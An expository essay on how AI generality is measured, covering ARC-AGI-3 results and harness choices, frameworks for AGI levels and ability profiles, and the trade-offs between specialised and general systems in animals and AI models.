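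Chollet largely accepted the complaint. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but said general settings open to every customer were fair. ARC Prize now reports a separate score for each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own tools to retain reasoning and condense long conversations.

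TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. The article is right that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra.

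The title goes too far, though. Retained reasoning contains no strategy for any game and only lets the model keep using what it has already worked out. Sol scored far below Astra with similar settings, although the comparison is rough because they may have played different games. The ability to learn these games depends on both the model and its memory. People also use working memory in the test, and they would probably need many more moves if they forgot their reasoning after each one. The Provider Adapter score therefore reflects conditions closer to those people played under, while the Standard score is better for comparing companies.

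Astra's results in the Standard harness fit this explanation. It scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For the maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for finding a route, fighting and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

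### How much a high score proves

Astra's results count against several earlier claims. In 2019 Chollet compared the neural networks of the time to the lookup table, though he allowed that methods derived from them might do better. Goertzel's description of language models as "closed-scope" implied that they could not handle contexts very different from their training text. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. A system that could only repeat stored answers could not do this in unfamiliar games.

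It is harder to tell how unfamiliar the games were. The foundation believes that companies had trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and 2. A model can repeatedly generate such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper's evidence is a remark in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but it does not show how much the data raised its score.

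For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published only 25 games and deliberately made the other 110 different. It also checked for overlap between games, treating two as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. But developers can still build games of the same general kind and train on those. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI did so. Outside researchers have only the public games, as in *Schema* (2026). The competition has stricter protection because entries run for nine hours on a single graphics processor without network access, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes. This excludes models that run on their makers' servers.

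Even if the games were entirely new to Astra, the score covers only part of Chollet's formula. It counts actions, a rough measure of experience within the game, but leaves out priors. Astra may resemble Cleo, who needed little practice because she already knew so much. The score also does not count computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

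The test's narrowness is a more serious limit on what it shows about breadth. All the games are turn-based puzzles on a grid, with fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize acknowledges this and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Success on one kind of puzzle can fail to carry over even to a similar kind. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but it got 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, or 38.3% with better memory, although all three tests use coloured grids and the same core knowledge.

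Astra's score is therefore strong evidence of broad generalisation within one family of games, but much weaker evidence of extreme generalisation. Chollet designed the original test to measure broad generalisation, and hoped that a system able to solve it could also learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and noted that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. To test this, researchers would need to check whether the systems that learn these games fastest also learn fastest when tasks have no grid, fixed rules or definite way to win.

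## Levels and ability profiles for placing AI systems

Regulators, employers and forecasters want to know how capable an AI system is overall, and they can't learn that from its score on one family of puzzles. Some researchers give each system a single place on a scale. Others score several abilities separately and report the results as a profile.

### Performance levels in two columns

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI and concludes that a useful one has to rate performance and generality separately. Its table has a row for each level of performance and separate columns for narrow and general systems. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The examples below come from the January 2024 version.

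| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None yet |
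| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None yet |

Each percentile is a system's rank among adults who have the relevant skill. A translation program is therefore ranked among bilingual people, not the general public, most of whom would fail the test completely.

Morris and colleagues rated the best language models of the time Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging in general ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that such models were already AGI because they could do many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth was essential, but did not think it was enough if a model was unreliable at coding or mathematics.

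The examples are nearly three years old, and current models would place higher on many tasks. It is hard to say whether any of them is now Competent in the general column, because the table has no standard list of tasks. Someone who tests models on essays and coding problems will get a different answer from someone who also tests them on running a small shop for a month.

### Five grades of generality

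The narrow column includes both a chess engine and Siri, which can set alarms, play music and answer questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the table a valuable starting point but argue that generality comes in degrees. They say we need to know how narrow or general a system is to forecast its impact. They propose five grades of generality, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task.

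| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| 2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo driverless car |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None |
| 5 | The full range of human cognitive tasks | None |

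Unlike the two-column table, the grades separate the Go program from the car. But they have no fixed standard of performance. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get a 3, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate a system's autonomy, the complexity of its goals and its effect on its surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one grade higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on each, but none of these ratings measures how often a system gets things right. The fourth grade also requires counting domains, and the count depends on how someone divides them.

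Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the grades mainly for regulation. A specialised system may do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once. People may use a general system in ways nobody anticipated, so rules for a single sector may not be enough.

### The European Union's legal test

European Union law classifies a model as either general-purpose or not, because makers of general-purpose models have extra duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. The Act does not define "significant generality" precisely, but one of its introductory recitals suggests that a model has it if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from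 a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turned this into a rule that is easier to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word), so a model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

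A frontier language model passes this test easily, while a chess engine fails however long it was trained, because it produces no language. A model that only transcribes speech could pass, since it produces text and may exceed the computation threshold, even though it does just one job. A robot controller that could cook, clean and fold clothes would fail, because it would produce neither language nor pictures. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions, so the broader wording of the Act decides such cases. The rule is easy to apply because a company knows how much computation it used, but computation is only a rough guide to breadth. As training methods improve, a model can reach the same breadth with less computation.

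### A score over ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities into a list of ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. Each ability is divided into narrower parts with sample questions. General knowledge, for example, is divided into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each, and one common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. An assessor adds up the points, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

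The framework describes what to test but does not fix the questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two assessors may reach different totals for the same system. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two OpenAI models.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
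| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film or a user's correction. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so information from one conversation is not available in the next unless other software saves it.

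### What an average hides

Because the abilities are weighted equally, that zero lowers GPT-5's total by only 10 points out of 100. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with no memory storage could still earn nine points by scoring 90% on speed, and doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain new information between sessions.

The table compares an imaginary system that scores 57% on all ten abilities with GPT-5, and with a version of GPT-5 whose memory storage score has improved to 10%. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together.

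| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 with 10% for memory storage | 58% | 49% | 10% |
| The even system | 57% | 57% | 57% |

GPT-5 and the even system have the same average score. But GPT-5 can't, without help, do a job that involves looking after clients and remembering their preferences from month to month, and only the minimum and the geometric mean reflect this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the average with a measure that scores uneven profiles lower.

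A well-educated deaf person might have a minimum score close to zero because of auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. The minimum also depends on only one of the ten scores, so one badly designed test can determine the result. The geometric mean uses all ten scores, but it jumps from 0% to 49% when GPT-5's memory improves slightly. An average suits work where strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, and a minimum suits work that needs all of them.

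### Percentiles of an adult sample

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) keep the scores for different faculties separate. They criticise earlier efforts for covering too little of human cognition and for weak comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

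Evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check them. The evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's score on each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms. This is an easier standard to meet than the one in *Levels of AGI*, where the 50th percentile refers only to people who have the skill.

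Burnell and colleagues judge a system largely by its weakest faculty. If it falls below the human median on any of the ten faculties, they expect it to struggle in at least some real situations. If it is above the median on all ten, they say it can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample. That follows for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. Suppose scores follow bell curves and each pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, about the figure for human tests. Then only one person in eleven is below the median on all ten faculties. The other ten would each score higher on at least one faculty than a system exactly at the median on all of them.

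Burnell and colleagues show three hypothetical profiles and give no results for real systems. They also say that good tests are still largely missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Matching abilities to demands

A percentile changes if the sample of people changes. Zhou and colleagues' general scales avoid this by rating what each question demands. For each ability, experts write a rubric that describes the levels of demand, starting from 0 for a question that does not need the ability. A language model then applies the rubrics to thousands of benchmark questions. One question might rate 3 for planning and 1 for language. A system's score on an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues tried 18 rubrics on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The ratings were better at predicting which questions a model would get right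 than methods that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially for new kinds of task.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, used a similar method to profile six systems. They wrote 18 rubrics for abilities that matter at work, with levels from 0 to 5, and two language models used the rubrics to rate about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. The researchers dropped two abilities, including attention, because the models' ratings hardly agreed on them. They merged the other 16 into eight because questions that demand one ability often demand certain others too.

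A system's margin on each ability is its capability minus the level the question demands. Suppose a question needs planning at level 3 and language at level 1, and a system has capabilities of 2 and 4. Its margins are −1 and +3. If strengths fully made up for weaknesses, the average margin of +1 would give it a 73% chance of success, using an S-shaped formula like the one in the Epoch Capabilities Index with a constant left out. If only the weakest ability counted, the chance would be 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a compromise that gives 42%. They chose it because it recovered the known abilities of simulated systems well, but those systems were simulated using the same rule, so the results don't show that real systems follow it.

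The six systems were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini.

| Ability | Average capability | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 5.59 | 59% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 59% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 59% |
| Episodic memory (memory of events) | 3.23 | 56% |
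| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 57% |
| Object permanence | 0.29 | 46% |

The systems were weakest at planning and reasoning about objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest capability overall and was far ahead on planning, scoring 4.25 against 2.37 for the next best system. The systems differed much less in factual knowledge and language. Prunty and colleagues conclude that the strongest models stand out for planning and control, but that their reasoning about objects has not kept up.

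The order of the abilities is less certain than it looks in the table. The percentages of correct answers are almost the same for every ability except object permanence and social cognition, because most questions need several abilities at once. The large differences in capability come from the statistical model, which infers them from the combinations of demands that cause failures. The three lowest abilities are also the hardest to separate statistically from the others. Prunty and colleagues warn that a level 4 on one rubric need not be as demanding as a level 4 on another, so comparing 5.59 with 0.29 is partly a comparison of rubrics. The weakness in object permanence is the best supported, since the systems also gave the fewest correct answers there. Comparisons between systems on the same ability are more reliable, though all six systems are older than GPT-6 Astra.

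Memory comes last in Hendrycks and colleagues' scores but not here, probably because benchmark questions are mostly self-contained and so can't test whether a system remembers something the next day.

### The jagged profile

Researchers call a profile *jagged* if the gap between its strong and weak points is much wider than it would be in a person. GPT-5's profile is an example, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories. Similar gaps can occur in people, but only rarely. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, although his intelligence test scores stayed normal.

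An employer hiring an accountant checks qualifications and assumes elementary abilities, such as knowing that a file still exists after someone closes the drawer. Prunty and colleagues point out that such assumptions are fairly safe for adults, who share a foundation of basic abilities, but unsafe for AI systems, which have a different history and structure. A model can fail a task because it lacks an elementary ability that nobody thought to test.

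Language models can have jagged profiles even though their benchmark scores are strongly correlated. The correlations mean that a model that is better than other models at one thing tends to be better at most things. A profile is jagged because abilities differ within one model. Prunty and colleagues' six systems show both patterns, since their profiles have nearly the same shape but differ in overall height.

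Jaggedness also helps explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. By his own scoring, the claim held under a performance-based definition, but not under the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues or Chollet. He argues that these definitions measure different quantities. If a system were equally strong on all of these quantities, the choice of definition would matter much less.

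*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Hendrycks co-wrote, advises governments not to wait for AGI. Abilities will arrive at different times, so there is no clear point at which AGI begins, and a system that can't fold clothes may still endanger national security. The paper recommends watching for three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. This is sensible advice about known dangers, but it doesn't cover other abilities that might prove dangerous.

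### Human abilities as a list for machines

These profiles all draw on the study of human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues justify this by saying that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. A list of human abilities is also practical for deciding which jobs a machine could take over, since people designed most jobs for people, but it may be the wrong list for describing a machine.

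A system's score depends partly on which abilities the list includes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains from a version of the human model that has 16. They did so deliberately, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use a generality score in which sensorimotor abilities make up half, so a chatbot that managed every cognitive task but no physical one would get only 50%.

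How the list divides abilities also affects the result. The 16-domain model treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. If they were combined, GPT-5 would score 20% on the combined ability, and its average over the resulting nine abilities would be 61% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues also include speed among their ten abilities, but Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. A machine's abilities also may not divide along human lines. Ilić and Gignac expected to find the Cattell-Horn-Carroll structure in language models but did not.

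Burnell and colleagues note that machines also have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers, producing images directly and taking in text without seeing it. They expect future versions of their list to include such abilities, though a human sample cannot provide percentiles for abilities no person has.

A more basic objection is that a test may measure one thing in a person and another in a machine. Psychologists use short stories to test whether children understand false beliefs, such as one about someone who looks for a toy where they left it, unaware that somebody has moved it. A language model has probably read many such stories, so it may recognise the pattern without working out what the character believes. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding from human-level answers that a system works as people do. Their main example is Centaur,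 a language model further trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that other language models, given a description of the task but not this training, matched people's choices in one well-known experiment about as well as Centaur did.

This is a good argument against treating Centaur's success as evidence of how people think. It is weaker against the ability profiles, because Morris and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues deliberately rate what a system can do, not how it does it. But it still matters when someone uses a profile to make predictions. If a system scores well on false-belief tests because the stories are familiar, the score is weak evidence of how it will handle a real quarrel between colleagues.

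### Whether tools count

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage also depends on what counts as part of the system. If a developer gives a chatbot a file for its notes, the chatbot may remember a user's preferences for months. Reynolds does not accept this as real memory and says models use external retrieval and very long inputs to "fake persistence".

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a test of the bare model would not represent what people use. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory.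 They suggest giving the people in the comparison group the same tools. That would make the comparison fair, but the quiz would then test people's ability to search too, instead of their memory.

Whether to test a system with its tools and memory depends on the purpose of the profile. A company that wants an assistant for its clients should test the chatbot with its notes file, because the clients will use the two together. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can learn from experience should test it without the file. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that adding tools or memory can change the profile of the same underlying model, and they see a case for reassessing systems regularly in each setting where people use them. Published profiles should at least state which tools the system had, as ARC Prize does when it reports a separate score for each harness.

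## When specialisation pays and when generality pays

Brains, computers and engineering teams all have limited resources, so effort spent on one task is usually unavailable for another. Whether to concentrate effort on a few tasks or spread it across many depends on how often each task comes up, how predictable that frequency is, and how much the tasks have in common.

### A budget of 100 units

Suppose an animal or a machine faces two tasks, A and B, and has 100 units of resources to put into mechanisms for doing them. A mechanism that gets *x* units succeeds at a rate of √(*x*/100). With 100 units it always succeeds, with 50 it succeeds 71% of the time, and with none it always fails.

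If nine problems in ten are of type A every year, a specialist that puts everything into A succeeds 90% of the time. An even split gives 71%. The best allocation puts about 99 units into A and gives 90.6%, so the specialist is close to the optimum even though it always fails at B.

Now suppose A makes up 90% of the problems in some years and B in others, with equal probability, and the budget must be fixed in advance. The specialist's success rate averages 50%, while the even split still gives 71%. The gap is wider for a lineage of animals, because the effects of good and bad years multiply across generations. If the number of offspring is proportional to success, a good year followed by a bad one multiplies the specialist's numbers by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5 for the even split.

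Another option is to learn which task is common this year. Suppose a mechanism that does this uses 30 units and puts the remaining 70 into that task. The success rate is then 0.9 × √0.7, or 75%, whichever task is common. This beats the even split but not the specialist in a stable world. If learning takes more than about 38 units, the even split is better.

Finally, suppose the tasks share a component, such as the eyesight needed both to find food and to avoid predators, and that up to 60 units spent on it count in full towards both tasks.

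| Allocation | Years when A is common | Years when B is common | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 50 on each | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 30 on learning, 70 on the common task | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60 shared, 20 on each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 60 shared, 40 on A | 98% | 80% | 89% |

With a shared component, even a system that leans heavily towards A does well at B. The gain from sharing depends on how well the component suits both tasks. If each shared unit were only half as useful for either task as a dedicated one, the fourth allocation would give each task the equivalent of 30 + 20 = 50 dedicated units, and its success rate would drop to 71%, the same as with separate mechanisms. If shared units were less useful than that, the success rate would be lower than with separate mechanisms.

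### Modules and the cost of general cognition

When a problem returns in every generation, natural selection tends to favour an inherited module for it, as Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) explain in *The evolution of general intelligence*. Modules are fast, reliable and efficient. Clark's nutcracker, for example, could evolve its memory for food caches without becoming better at anything else. Selection may be able to add or change one module without disturbing the rest, which would make modular minds easier to evolve, although some biologists dispute this.

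The drawback of specialisation is rigidity. A digging wasp follows a fixed series of actions to measure the hole where it will leave a larva and its prey. If interrupted at any point, it restarts the whole series.

General cognition is harder to explain. It probably needs a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. A general learner may also learn the wrong thing, or learn the right thing too late. A young monkey that had to learn by trial and error which snakes are dangerous might not survive its first mistake. Burkart and colleagues therefore expect general intelligence to evolve mainly where social or physical conditions are unpredictable. Animals can also practise a learned skill until it works much like a module, so not all automatic behaviour is inherited.

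### Cognitive buffers and cultural intelligence

The *cognitive buffer hypothesis* holds that selection favours general intelligence directly, because flexible behaviour helps animals survive new or changing conditions. Some of the evidence comes from a 2005 study by Daniel Sol and colleagues, which examined more than 600 cases where people had released birds outside their native range. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but it is a correlation, and what large brains are useful for now may not be why they evolved.

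The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* gives a larger role to what young animals can learn from others. A young orangutan that watches its mother open a spiny fruit doesn't have to work out the method alone. Social learning makes a large brain useful sooner and more reliably, and selection for social learning may also improve individual learning. Burkart and colleagues favour a broad version of this hypothesis. They argue that large brains can evolve only in animals with slow lives and good chances of survival, because large brains take a long time to grow and useful skills take a long time to learn.

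Sofia Forss and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 with two closely related species of orangutan. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they should have experienced stronger selection for learning. In zoos, where both species live in similar conditions, the Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems. This is good evidence because the similar conditions control for much of the animals' present environment, but it is only one comparison, between two species that differ in more than sociability.

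Octopuses are a difficult case for the cultural hypothesis. Most of them live alone except when mating, have short lives and many predators, and produce thousands of young, most of which die young. Yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate, and they explore, play, use tools and recognise individual people. Almost none of this can come from social learning, and their short, dangerous lives are the opposite of what Burkart and colleagues consider necessary. The cognitive buffer hypothesis fits them better, since flexibility might help an animal that hunts varied prey among many predators. But a few impressive behaviours do not show that octopus intelligence is general in the sense of a positive manifold.

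The two hypotheses are partly compatible. In the worked example, the cognitive buffer hypothesis concerns how unpredictable the years are, and the cultural hypothesis concerns how many units learning takes. Evidence from octopuses suggests that learning can sometimes be worthwhile without help from others, while evidence from orangutans suggests that it is worthwhile more often with such help. Biologists would need many groups of related species to separate the two effects, some in which social learning varies but the environment does not, and others in which the environment varies but social learning does not.

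Programs that evolve on a computer usually acquire only the few skills their task requires. In 2016 Christopher Stanton and Jeff Clune rewarded simulated agents for showing as many new behaviours as possible within their lifetimes, and the agents evolved to explore and acquire a range of skills. Selection for varied behaviour can therefore produce generalists, but the experimenters imposed that selection, and it may be rare in nature.

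### Transfer and forgetting in AI models

In a neural network, the shared component is the model's parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 1)² on task A and (*w* − 3)² on task B. Two separate models could have no error, with *w* = 1 for A and *w* = 3 for B. A single model trained equally on both tasks settles at *w* = 2, with an error of 1 on each. Researchers call it *negative transfer* when learning one task worsens performance on another in this way. If the same value of *w* were best for both tasks, examples of one would help with the other, and transfer would be positive.

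The same model shows how *catastrophic forgetting* happens. If it learns A first and then trains only on B, *w* moves from 1 to 3, and the error on A rises from 0 to 4. The examples from B don't penalise the model for getting worse at A. Forgetting is a common problem in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower task. A chatbot fine-tuned only on legal contracts may become worse at ordinary conversation.

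Developers can limit forgetting by mixing in examples of the old tasks, or by freezing the old parameters and adding new ones. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) used both methods in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They built a system called Queen by connecting a specialised chess network to a small language model. In the first phase of training, they froze both models and trained little more than the connection. The training questions progressed from where the pieces stand to what would be possible after several moves, and each new stage repeated some earlier questions.

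Real models have billions of parameters, so there may be settings that serve many tasks well. In a small experiment on helpful transfer between tasks, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*) trained one language model only to choose chess moves and another on four chess tasks, such as listing a piece's legal moves and picking the worst of five moves. Both received the same amount of training. The second model chose better moves, even though it spent much less of its training on choosing them. The four tasks are closely related, however, so the result doesn't show that learning chess would help with unrelated tasks.

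Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue for specialised AI, see the design of some large models as a concession to their view. These models send each piece of input through only a few of their many groups of parameters, known as experts. Goldfeder and colleagues call this internal specialisation, which is fair, but the experts need not specialise in subjects as people do. The developers of Mixtral, an open model of this type, found no obvious division of its experts by topic. Such a model is also a single product that one company trains as a whole, so it is better evidence for specialisation within a system than for building separate systems.

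### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised system, o1-ioi, with a more general successor. OpenAI built o1-ioi by training o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming and adding a strategy that people had designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. The system divided each problem into its subtasks, wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

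The next model, o3, had none of this machinery. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had done the most computation. During training, o3 had developed some checking methods of its own, such as writing a slow but simple program and comparing its answers with those of a faster one.

| System | Rating on Codeforces, a contest website | IOI 2024 points (gold needed about 360) |
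|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the selection strategy | 1807 | 156 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

The hand-built strategy added about 400 rating points to o1-ioi, but the next general model, o3, gained more without it. However, o3 also had much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and some newer training data, so the comparison was not matched. A fairer test would also have given o3 the hand-built strategy. Some evidence suggests that such strategies still help weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process of generating, grouping and ranking programs that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download.

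Mathematics contests followed a similar course. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Google's developers had given their model extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems, so it was not a pure generalist.

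Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. But they point out that a system can specialise in a domain without built-in knowledge of it, as AlphaZero did with chess. The contest results are strong evidence against relying on strategies written by people, but they are weaker evidence against specialised training, because nobody has published what o3's methods would achieve with all the training devoted to programming.

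### Where specialists still lead

No general model plays chess nearly as well as a dedicated engine. On the rating list that Dionisopoulos and colleagues cite, Stockfish stood at 3652 in April 2026 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444. On a different scale, where the median grandmaster is at 2730, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. But general models have improved quickly. The best one in *LLM CHESS* (2025) was rated only about 758, on a third scale.

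Queen reached an Elo rating of 2697 and can explain its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports the paper's ratings for Queen's parts. The chess network alone rates 2987, while the language model without it rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Under the usual rating formula, the 290-point gap between the network and Queen means that the network alone would score about 84% against Queen. Adding language gave the specialist a second ability but made it noticeably weaker at chess.

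Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It compares a protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other species. Positions that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The system learned to predict shapes from a large public archive of structures that laboratories had measured. A general language model would normally run AlphaFold or a similar program to get a structure, since training on text gives it little practice in placing thousands of atoms precisely.

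Chess and protein folding have fixed rules or physical laws, a narrow kind of input and plenty of suitable training data, so a specialised system's design can stay useful for years. Programming and mathematics problems are more varied and are stated in words, so they probably share more with the rest of a language model's training. This would explain why general models caught up with specialised ones first in programming and mathematics, but four fields are too few to establish a rule.

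### Comparisons that include cost

A specialist can be worth using even if it is no better than a generalist, because it may be cheaper. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. It also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained to choose software tools beat a general model with 402 billion parameters at that task. The paper proposes a chip for running small models, which is a reason to emphasise such results, but their direction is plausible because choosing a tool is a narrow, repetitive task to which most of a large model's knowledge is irrelevant.

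Savings from a specialised system can also be too small to matter. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 medical cases at $72 with its own system, which is built around a small model, against $110 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls the difference "material", but a clinic with 10,000 cases a year would save at most $56, which one extra misdiagnosis could easily outweigh. If the small system cost $10,000 to build and check, recovering that money at that rate would take about 1.8 million cases.

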